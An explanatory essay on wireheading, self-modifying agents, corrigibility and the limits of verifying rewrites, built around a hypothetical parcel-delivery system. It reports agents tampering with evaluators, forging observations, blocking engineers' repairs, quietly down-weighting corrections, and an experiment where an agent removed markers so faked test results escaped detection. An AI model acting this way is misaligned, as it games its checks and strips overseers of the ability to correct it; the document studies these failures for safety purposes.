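Picking B is wireheading, since the system raises its score by tampering with the evaluator instead of delivering the parcels. An engineer can test for this by asking the system to score the same undelivered load with and without the rewrite. If the rewrite raises the score, the system is judging the plan with its future evaluator.

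### Scoring predictions with the present evaluator

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and tries to maximize the total. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objects that such an agent has the goal of getting rewards, which is not a goal people have. He proposes instead an observation-utility agent, which applies a utility function to the whole history of its actions and observations.

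Let h be a possible history and P(h | a) its probability if the agent takes action a. The two agents score the action as follows:

- reinforcement learning: the sum over all h of P(h | a) × (total reward recorded in h);
- observation-utility: the sum over all h of P(h | a) × U(h), where U is the agent's present utility function.

Tampering with the source of the rewards puts large numbers into h. The first formula uses those numbers as the score. In the second, they are only observations, and U can assign them zero weight, so that Plan B gains nothing from them.

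### Forged observations

An agent can leave its utility function alone and still deceive it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it:

- A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward. It does so, at the latest, once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If honest work earns 10 out of a possible 100, r is 0.1 and the threshold is about 53%.
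- A goal-seeking agent gets utility once its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the utility. If forging the observations takes one step and reaching the goal takes six, it uses the box once it thinks there is a 2^(−5), or 3%, chance that the box exists.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, sets the box to show something easy to predict.
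- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Forged observations tell it nothing about the world behind the box, so the ideal version does not use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges everything by its present utility function, as Dewey recommends, but that function depends only on observations. The agent can therefore satisfy it by using a "delusion box" to alter what it observes. In the same way, the delivery system could keep its evaluator and forge the drivers' confirmations. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine's rule for rewrites, which requires proof that a change is beneficial, would not prevent this, because using the box really does raise expected reward.

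One repair is to have the evaluator score what the agent predicts will happen to the parcels, rather than what the agent predicts it will see. The agent then scores a plan 0 if it expects to read "delivered" on its screen while the parcels sit in the depot. For this to work, the designer must identify which part of the agent's world model represents the parcels, which is difficult if the agent learned the model itself. Another repair is to include the agent's actions in the utility function's input, so that the function can assign a lower score to a history in which the agent programmed the box.

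Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible change replaces the agent with a program that always gets zero reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because it has already set the box to give the maximum reward and only the loss of its code could lower that. A system that had carried out Plan B would therefore have a reason to stop engineers from restoring the old evaluator, so it might not sit idle.

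### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, separate two choices that a designer has to make. One is whether the agent scores later outcomes with its present or its future utility function. The other is whether it predicts its later actions from its present policy or from the policy it will have after the change. They define three agents:

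- A *hedonistic* agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will make all its later choices, even after a plan has replaced that policy.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts that the new policy will make the later choices.

To see the difference between the last two, suppose there is an equally valuable load tomorrow. Suppose also that Plan C delivers today's parcels and then makes the same rewrite as Plan B. After the rewrite every action scores 100, so the system has no reason to deliver anything, and we can assume it doesn't. The totals for the two days are:

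| Plan | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliver today, keep the evaluator | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: deliver nothing, rewrite the evaluator | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| C: deliver today, then rewrite the evaluator | 200 | 20 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if utility at each step has a maximum, no policy scores higher for the hedonistic agent than rewriting its utility function to always output that maximum. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever.

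The ignorant agent gives A and C the same score, because it expects to deliver tomorrow's parcels either way. It has no motive to damage itself, but nothing stops it from doing so by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent without meaning to, by giving it a world model in which actions affect only the outside world.

Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly than most writers, only for tampering with the rewards or evidence that come from the environment. They treat the chess agent's command as self-modification. Because of this distinction, their results don't cover an agent that alters the chess program to report wins it hasn't earned.

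### When an agent keeps its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for realistic agents. If such an agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later action is also optimal by that function, whatever changes the agent has made to itself.

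The proof goes one step at a time:

1. The first action is optimal by the original utility function, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy now in charge also chooses optimally by that function, and considers installing a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation.
3. The new policy cannot do better than optimal after any other observation, so nothing makes up for this loss.
4. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above 0. The loss therefore lowers the expected utility of installing the new policy below that of keeping the original one.
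5. An optimal agent does not install it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the argument repeats.

The theorem permits harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. It also covers ties, whereas an earlier version, published by Bill Hibbard in 2012, assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it has a strict incentive to. Everitt and colleagues observe that under this assumption the result would hold even for ignorant agents. In the table, an ignorant agent that broke ties in favour of not modifying itself would pick A.

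The result depends on strong assumptions. Utility is a discounted sum, so the distant future counts for little. The utility function and the environment may depend on what the agent does after a self-modification, but not on the modification itself. This resembles the fairness condition in the tiling theorems for UDT. The agent must also know which of its actions would modify it and how. The result also covers only situations that actually arise, so a new policy may behave badly in a situation the agent never expects to reach.

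The argument for goal preservation also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. *Embedded* agents have limited time and memory, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the argument applies to them. An agent that sometimes picks the wrong action may also pick the wrong successor. If that successor makes mistakes more often, it is more likely to choose its own successor badly, so small errors can compound.

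Even a perfect realistic agent preserves whatever its first utility function says, including the mistakes.

### Errors that a search finds

Suppose the evaluator's errors are random and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to overrate a plan as to underrate it. If the system scores 100 plans that are all worth 10, the highest score will be about 12.5 on average. With a million plans, it will be about 14.9. No individual score is biased, but picking the highest one favours plans that the evaluator has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

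The usual remedy is to pull each score towards the average. If the true values of plans vary as much as the errors do, a plan that scores 14 when the average is 10 is probably worth about 12. This corrects the system's expectations, which helps it decide whether any of its plans is better than a safe alternative. But if every score is equally unreliable, the correction leaves the plans in the same order, so the system picks the same plan as before.

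Rare, large errors cause more trouble. Suppose the present evaluator counts a parcel as delivered once it leaves the van, and gives extra credit for speed. Plan D is to dump every parcel in a lay-by five minutes from the depot. The evaluator scores the outcome 100, although it is worth 0 to the company. The error is in the evaluator, since the system predicted the outcome correctly and did not tamper with anything.

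If one plan in 100,000 gets a high score by changing the evaluator, a system that considers 100 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A system that considers a million is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it scores far above the others. More computing power therefore makes the choice worse, as it does in the five-and-ten problem. The warning sign is a winning plan that scores far above every plan the designers used to check the evaluator.

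### Turner's objection to maximising ratings

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that aim to find plans an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator might be a learned model, a simulated person or a panel of experts. Any evaluator people can build will overrate some plans, and an agent that aims at high ratings has a reason to look for those plans. Even if the agent knows a rating is mistaken, it has no reason to reject the plan. Improving the evaluator may reduce its errors, but a more capable agent is better at finding those that remain.

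He contrasts this with an agent that cares about the thing itself. This agent also has to judge its plans, but it uses the judgement as a tool. If it suspects that Plan D scores well only because of how the evaluator counts parcels, it has a reason to drop D. It also has a reason to avoid searches that are likely to turn up persuasive but bad plans, just as a person who wants to save money might avoid a skilled salesman.

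One reply is that this contrast may be less sharp than it seems. Any planner has to compare plans, and whatever it uses to compare them will have errors. If the agent that cares about deliveries considers a million plans and picks the one that seems best, the optimiser's curse applies to it too. Turner answers that an agent does not have to search that way, and can instead think of a few promising plans, improve them, and stop.

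Another reply is that the evaluator only has to be right about the plans the agent considers, not every possible plan, and its designers can keep correcting it as they find mistakes. This is reasonable when the search is narrow, but it gets weaker as the search widens. The alternative is also hard to put into practice, because a designer can write down a procedure that searches for high ratings, but nobody has a reliable method for making a system care about deliveries rather than some measure of them. Turner's argument therefore gives designers a good reason to limit how hard an agent searches for plans that a fixed evaluator rates highly, even if they don't know how to build the kind of agent he prefers.

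### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as a way to limit the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as part of an error-tolerant framework for software agents, and gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that human dispatchers tend to make. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their base probabilities.

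This limits the harm from overrated plans. Let c(p) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates plan p, or 0 if it doesn't.

1. If the base distribution gives plan p a probability of D(p), the quantiliser picks p with a probability of at most D(p)/q.
2. The expected overestimate is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times c(p).
3. So the quantiliser's expected overestimate is at most 1/q times the average overestimate under the base distribution.

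Suppose the average overestimate is 0.001 and the quantiliser picks from the top 1% of plans. Its expected overestimate is then at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit if, for example, Plan D is one of 100,000 equally likely plans and the evaluator overrates D by 100 and judges the others correctly. The average overestimate is then 100/100,000 = 0.001. The top 1% contains 1,000 plans, so the quantiliser picks D once in 1,000 times, for an expected overestimate of 100/1,000 = 0.1. A maximiser picks D every time and overestimates by 100.

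However, the quantiliser also passes over the best honest plan most of the time. It needs a base distribution that rarely produces disasters, and someone has to choose q. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.000001, the bound in the example rises to 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states show a reward of δ or more. If k is the fraction of states with false rewards, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √k, and the agent's average true reward is then at least (1 − √k)². With false rewards in 1% of states,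 the threshold is 0.9 and the average true reward is at least 0.81. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward could get a true reward of 0.

However, a quantiliser has no reason to stay a quantiliser. Suppose its top 1% of plans score 12 on average, while a maximiser would find Plan D and score 100. The quantiliser can consider a plan to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Its present evaluator scores this plan by its predicted outcome, 100, which puts it in the top 1%. The evaluator doesn't count the quantiliser's restraint, because that restraint is in the procedure for picking plans. A quantiliser is therefore not reflectively consistent, since it would favour maximising if it used its evaluator to choose between the two methods.

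The random choice gives some protection. If human dispatchers would choose such a rewrite once in a million plans, the quantiliser chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions. But over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%, and the rewritten system will not change back. The designer could remove such plans from the base distribution, but would have to recognise every plan that has the same effect, including one that builds a separate maximiser.

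### Why a loyal agent resists repairs

Suppose the engineers discover how the evaluator counts parcels and want to change it to count only those handed to a customer. After the repair, the system would deliver more carefully and more slowly. The present evaluator gives the system's current routine a score of 10 and the slower routine a 4. The system could block the repair, for example by changing a password, but doing so would take 1 point off its score.

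A realistic agent predicts both outcomes and scores them with its present evaluator. Allowing the repair scores 4 and blocking it scores 9, so the agent blocks the repair. The same calculation led it to reject Plan B. In both cases, changing the evaluator would lead to outcomes that the present evaluator scores lower, and the scores don't show that Plan B would vandalize the evaluator while the repair would correct it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents, which resist changes even if the designers specified the first utility function incorrectly. The ability to accept such corrections is called corrigibility.

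One fix is to make the system indifferent to the change. If the system received 6 extra points whenever the engineers replaced its evaluator, allowing the replacement would score 4 + 6 = 10, the same as if the engineers had never proposed it, while blocking it would still score 9. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) presents an "indifferent" agent for the related case of a system that learns its values and might otherwise have a motive to interfere with the learning.

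A weakness of indifference is that an agent whose score is unaffected by repairs has no reason to keep them possible. If disconnecting the line that engineers use for maintenance would raise its score by even 0.1 points, the agent would disconnect it.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent might accept repairs for a better reason if it treated its evaluator as a guess about what people want. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its current evaluator is right. If the evaluator is right, the current routine is worth 10 and the repaired one 4. If the evaluator is wrong, customers never get their parcels, and the current routine is worth −20 and the repaired one 10. Suppose also that the engineers are right 90% of the time about whether a repair is needed.

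- Blocking any repair is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Leaving it to the engineers is worth 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) + 0.4 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20)) = 8.4.

The system has a strong reason to let the engineers decide, because their decision is evidence about its goal. That reason disappears as the system becomes more confident that its evaluator is right. At 99% confidence, blocking the repair is worth 9.7 and deferring to the engineers is worth about 9.4. With these numbers, the system starts to resist repairs once its confidence passes about 98%.

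This is harmless if the confidence is justified, but the confidence may be misplaced. If the correct goal is not among those the system considers, evidence can make it very confident in the best of the wrong ones. The engineers would then have to repair the way it learns about goals, and the system would judge that repair using the way it learns now. Uncertainty delays the conflict and makes it less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

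An agent that learns its goal can also interfere with the learning. Dewey proposes a value learner, which has a probability for each of many possible utility functions. It scores an action by

the sum over h of P(h | a) × the sum over U of P(U | h) × U(h),

so it judges each possible history by the utility functions that the history itself supports. Suppose the system has two candidate goals, handing parcels to customers and getting them off the vans. It can achieve a score of 10 on the first and 100 on the second. One manager would tell it to pursue the first goal, and another would tell it to pursue the second. If P(U | h) simply follows whichever manager it asks, asking the second leads to a score of 100, and it asks the second. It has carried out Plan B by choosing its teacher. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

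Scoring everything with present values instead causes the opposite problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. A commenter in *value learners and wireheading* says we call such behaviour forward thinking when we approve of the earlier agent's values and self-sabotage when we don't.

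Both problems arise because the system's actions can determine what its goal is. If the goal is already fixed, the managers' answers are only evidence about it. The system then learns nothing from asking a manager whose answer it can predict, and it can't expect to make the easier goal more probable by choosing whom to ask. But the designer has to specify in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, and a mistake in that specification is as hard to correct as a mistake in the evaluator.

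Some changes to values are improvements even by the old standard. Suppose the evaluator gives 10 points to any delivered parcel. On reflection, the system might give 16 points to a parcel handed over in person and 4 to one left in the rain. If its present routine produces each result half the time, the average is still 10, but the system can now aim to hand over every parcel in person and score 16. This resembles the argument for using free evidence. London and Mohseni (2025) report that agents who refine their preferences in realistic ways systematically do better than agents who maximise a fixed utility function. When such agents bargain, the refinement tends to leave every party better off. They also point out that the best arguments for maximising expected utility assume stable values. But their results concern values that become more detailed, and do not help an agent decide whether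 to accept a repair that contradicts its present evaluator.

### Changes that damage later learning

A self-modification can raise the score and still do lasting harm, even if it leaves the evaluator unchanged. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that change how they learn. It calls the mismatch between what makes a change look good on the available evidence and what a system needs to keep learning reliably the "utility-learning tension".

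Suppose the delivery system predicts from the time of day whether a certain street will be jammed. It has 20 records, all from different times, and predicts a jam whenever some polynomial in the time is positive. It can edit its own code to allow polynomials of a higher degree. Each increase lets it fit the records at least as well as before, so if the system scores itself by its fit, raising the degree never lowers its score. At degree 19, it can match all 20 records exactly, whatever pattern of jams they contain, including a jam caused by a burst water main. Its predictions for new days may then be little better than guesses.

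The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of prediction rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d used in this way, it is d + 1. If a family's VC dimension is finite, and only then, some number of examples is enough to learn any pattern in the family to a given accuracy, however the cases are distributed.

Wang and colleagues consider the set of all prediction rules that a system could reach through the edits it would accept. They prove that the learning guarantee still holds if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but if a system can move among infinitely many such families, the rules it can reach may together have an infinite VC dimension. Switching to a different learning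 algorithm does not restore the guarantee.

Their repair, the Two-Gate rule, accepts an edit only if it passes both of these conditions:

- The new version's error on a separate set of validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest amount by which the validation error is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
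- The new version belongs to a collection of rules which the designer fixed beforehand and whose VC dimension is below a set limit.

With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the system replaces a version with a validation error of 0.30 only if the new version's validation error is 0.25 or less. Even if validation understates the new version's error by 0.02 and overstates the old one's by 0.02, the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. This also limits the number of edits. If the system's true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the collection has a true error of 0.10, the system can accept at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.01 = 20 edits.

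The guarantee assumes that the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of traffic. A system that loses the guarantee may still learn, because the guarantee covers even the worst possible distribution. Large neural networks often predict well although they are far more flexible than such guarantees allow. To show that a system would keep adding capacity without limit, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that rewards capacity directly. The more general danger can arise in any system that accepts such edits and has no cap on its capacity.

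The rule works only if it stays in place, and a system that would score higher without the limit has a reason to weaken it. Similarly, a quantiliser has no reason to keep its restraint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that anything protecting the rule would also need protection, and they do not claim to solve this problem.

The same researchers connect this to human correction in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They call a system teachable if it can still learn from new human feedback after any sequence of edits that its controls permit. In their simplest example of how a system stops being teachable, it learns from its task reward and from human corrections, and it can change the weight of each. If corrections tend to lower its reward, reducing their weight raises it. If ten edits each halve that weight, a correction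 has less than a thousandth of its original effect, while the system keeps improving at its task.

Such a system accepts every correction but changes very little in response, whereas the realistic agent blocks repairs. It can also learn a handful of corrections as special cases, so that it stops leaving parcels in the lay-by the engineers complained about and uses the next one along the road. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some of the system's capacity to learn for corrections, so that ordinary edits cannot use it up. Their evidence so far is a small study on artificial data, which illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs in deployed systems.

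## Checking a system that rewrites itself

The Two-Gate rule accepts an edit only if it passes a test that the designer fixed beforehand. Suppose the delivery company's engineers want a similar test for safety, one that tells them before the system installs a new planner whether that planner will ever return a plan that abandons parcels in a lay-by. No program can answer that question correctly for every planner, even when given the planner's complete code.

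### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If such a decider existed, another program could use quining to get its own source code, run the decider on that code, and then do the opposite of what the decider predicted.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. Each program computes a function, which is undefined on inputs where the program never halts. If a set P contains some of these functions but not all of them, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's function is in P.

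The proof for the lay-by rule runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a planner is safe, meaning that it never returns a plan that abandons parcels.
2. Take any program M, and write a planner that first runs M and then, if M halts, returns a plan that abandons every parcel.
3. If M halts, this planner is unsafe. If M runs forever, the planner never returns a plan, so it is safe.
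4. D's verdict on the planner therefore settles whether M halts. Since M could be any program, D would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

A planner that never returns a plan is useless, but also requiring it to return one doesn't help the engineers, because the theorem applies to that requirement too.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can correctly tell, for every planner, whether it behaves safely. The theorem covers only behaviour, so software can still check a planner's text, for example to confirm that it has fewer than 1,000 lines. Engineers can also prove that a particular planner is safe, such as one that only picks from ten approved routes.

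### Safety after the next rewrite

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to systems that change themselves. The paper represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that takes the current version's code and returns the next version's. Even if the current version is certified safe, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next version will be safe.

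Suppose the delivery system now picks from ten approved routes, and tonight it will install the planner that runs M first. The engineers can work out the new code in advance, but to judge it, they have to answer the question that Rice's theorem shows no general method can answer.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to audit a fully general system must be fully general too, so it also needs a supervisor, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is "narrow" instead of general.

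This conclusion is too strong for a system whose designers choose how it may change. Suppose a fixed outer program discards every plan that includes a stop at a lay-by. The planner inside can rewrite itself every night and keep producing new kinds of route, but no plan with such a stop leaves the system. The outer program also ends the regress of supervisors, because it can check finished plans without analyzing the planner. It can be a few lines long, and the engineers can prove it correct.

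Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and argues that every containment method gives up one of three things: the system's freedom to make any change, a limit on how long verification takes, or an exact guarantee. The outer program gives up the first, since the system may not rewrite it. Whether the system still counts as "general" is partly a matter of definition. The more practical limit is that a simple filter works only for rules it can check on a single plan. For example, it can detect a lay-by in a list of stops but can't check whether customers will be satisfied in a year.

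### What checkable evidence can establish

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether the program may run. Each verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper is relevant here because a proposed rewrite is a program that someone has to admit or refuse. It does not study self-modification directly, since the gatekeeper and its rules never change.

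What such evidence can establish depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violator? | Can evidence clear every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never abandon a parcel | Yes | No |
| Never let published timetables depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, for the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

If a planner abandons a parcel, a record of its run up to that point proves the violation, but no finite record can prove that a planner will never abandon one, because it might do so at the next step.

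The secrecy rule is harder to check because even violations can go undetected. Suppose a program publishes a timetable at once if the secret is 0, but runs another program, M, first if the secret is 1. The output reveals the secret only if M never halts, and no kind of evidence can establish this for every M that never halts. The rule about customers has the same problem, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

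A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program must also miss some safe ones. Suppose a planner searches for evidence, valid under the gatekeeper's rules, that the planner itself is safe, and abandons the parcels if it finds that evidence. If the evidence existed, the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe planner, so the evidence does not exist. The planner therefore searches forever and never abandons a parcel, which makes it safe but uncertified. If the gatekeeper's rules take n bits, the planner takes n bits plus a constant, because it has to contain those rules. Adding a rule to admit this planner makes the set of rules longer, and the new set misses another planner built the same way.

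A safe program can also be hard to certify even if it doesn't refer to the gatekeeper. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Suppose a planner searches for a counterexample and abandons the parcels only if it finds one. That planner is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from specially designed programs and is not typical. This is somewhat reassuring for engineers who check code written in good faith, but less so if a system searches through many rewrites for one that passes the check, since a wide search tends to find rare cases.

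### Admitting only programs that halt

Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, so one proposal is to allow only programs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a version of it to a 2025 paper by Melo and co-authors, who would restrict AI systems to finite designs that are guaranteed to halt.

Guaranteeing that a program halts is not enough if it can receive infinitely many inputs. Suppose a planner takes an order number n and runs M for n steps. If M has halted by then, the planner abandons the parcel. Otherwise, the planner delivers it. The planner halts on every order, but it is safe only if M never halts.

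If the engineers limit the inputs and the running time as well, they can in principle test every case, but an input of only 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must spend close to T steps on some program, so checking that program takes about as long as running it for T steps.

Gumbau Mezquita's own objection uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts, so no procedure can list exactly those sentences that are true in *every* finite structure. Engineers therefore have no general method for certifying a safety rule across all the finite configurations that a system might adopt. They can instead check each configuration before the system adopts it, but then they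 need a new check at every rewrite.

### Admitting a rewrite only with a proof

Another reply is to refuse any rewrite that arrives without a proof of safety. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a gate, because the gate does not have to recognize every safe rewrite and will reject many of them. Whoever proposes the rewrite has to find the proof, which may be very hard, while the gate only has to check it.

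Programmers have built programs that modify themselves since the 1980s but found them almost impossible to reason about. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that such reasoning is now practical because small, trusted proof checkers work on large programs and language models can propose changes together with their proofs.

The design has three parts. The substrate is the system that may change, the gate checks evidence, and the proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program. In the worked example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level stores its rule for applying functions as data, and a program one level down can request a change to that rule. In the example's notation, (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. An expression such as (2 3 4) normally has no value, because 2 is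 not a function.

1. The proposer submits a new rule, under which a number in the first position means multiplication.
2. It attaches a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour without disturbing what existing programs do.
3. The kernel of Lean, its core program, checks the proof.
4. The proof is valid, so the gate installs the rule. From then on (2 3 4) gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

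Amin also tried a change that would double every numerical result. Under this change, (+ 1 2) would give 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists, and the kernel rejected the change before it reached the running system. If every admitted change conservatively extends the version before it, the latest version conservatively extends the original.

A conservative extension preserves every existing result, including mistakes. If the delivery system's evaluator wrongly counts a parcel as delivered once it leaves the van, fixing the error would change an existing result, so this gate would block the fix. The engineers would need a different policy, such as requiring a proof that the change affects only results on an approved list.

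Amin's tower allows such changes of policy, because a program can modify a gate through the gate one level up. But anyone relying on the tower must still trust some gate that nothing above it has checked. If a gate had to approve its own replacement merely because the replacement accepts only proofs in the same formal system, it would run into the Löbian obstacle. A tower that avoided this would need a stronger system at each level. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

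This gate also accepts a weaker proof than the original Gödel machine required, because the proof only has to show that a change obeys the policy, not that the change is an improvement.

### Limiting what new code may do

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding check for agents that write their own tools. The system, built at Amazon, runs language-model agents inside a program written in Lean. Each agent has a grant that lists what the agent may do, such as read one folder or contact one website. At start-up the program creates a digital token for each permission in the grant, and an operation that accesses files, the network or another program needs the matching token.

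Suppose an agent keeps repeating the same steps, such as collecting unfinished jobs from hundreds of files. It can write the steps once as a Lean program whose type lists the permission tokens it needs. The type checker verifies that the program uses no others. If the agent already holds those tokens, L3M offers it the program as a new tool, which extends the agent's abilities without adding to its permissions.

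Eisenach and colleagues specify what each guarantee depends on. The Lean kernel has checked a theorem that an admitted program uses only approved operations, but the theorem covers only the operations the program names directly. Users also have to trust the software that translates Lean text into the form the kernel checks. The way L3M is built prevents agents from forging tokens, but no proof covers this.

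The designers also separate duties, so that no agent can both create an effect and authorise it. For example, an agent can edit a script that builds software, but a person has to approve the exact text, and any later edit cancels the approval.

For the delivery system, this kind of check could ensure that a new traffic tool reads only the traffic files and contacts nobody. It wouldn't ensure that the tool interprets those files correctly.

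### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Most useful changes to an AI system come without any proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which might help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. Their system therefore tests each rewrite on programming tasks:

1. An archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes.
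2. The procedure picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it gets a larger set of tasks.
5. If the new agent's code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

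After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added features such as replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

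Two comparisons suggest that both the self-modification and the archive helped. When the first agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed. When each change had to build on the latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder. In the main SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended that lineage.

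Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the first agent's 20.0%.

### What a higher score leaves open

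A benchmark score can overstate how much a system has improved, especially if the same tasks were used to select the best version. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the score is about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference, though the optimiser's curse may also have contributed.

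The experiment also did not directly test how well an agent modifies itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use the benchmark score as a proxy, assuming that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at modifying itself, since changing its own code is a programming task. This is plausible, but fixing a known bug with tests available is easier than deciding which change to one's own code will help ten versions later. They also treat benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of progress, because the benchmarks don't measure properties such as safety or how well people can understand the code.

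One of their experiments shows how a rewrite can raise the score without solving the problem. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run any test. The researchers tried to evolve an agent that would prevent this. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool. The scoring program then looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, because their presence there would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

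After two modifications, one agent achieved the perfect score of 2.0. Despite instructions not to change the markers in its code, it had removed them, so the model could still invent test results but the scoring program could not detect them. Another agent reached 1.67 with honest improvements. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the score still depended on markers in code that the agents could edit.

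### Keeping the scorer out of reach

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter separation between agents and the program that checks them. The agents prove mathematical theorems in Lean and can rewrite their own instructions, tools and working methods. A fixed program that they can't edit holds the problems, runs Lean and records the scores. When an agent reports a proof, this program ignores the report and rechecks the submitted proof against the original theorem. It also rejects commands that an agent could use to substitute an easier theorem or skip part of a proof.

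Lean checks the agents' proofs, so the agents cannot gain credit for false theorems. It does not check their rewrites, and nothing else proves that a rewrite is safe or useful. A rewritten agent only has to pass basic tests to show that its code runs, and its score then determines how likely it is to become a parent.

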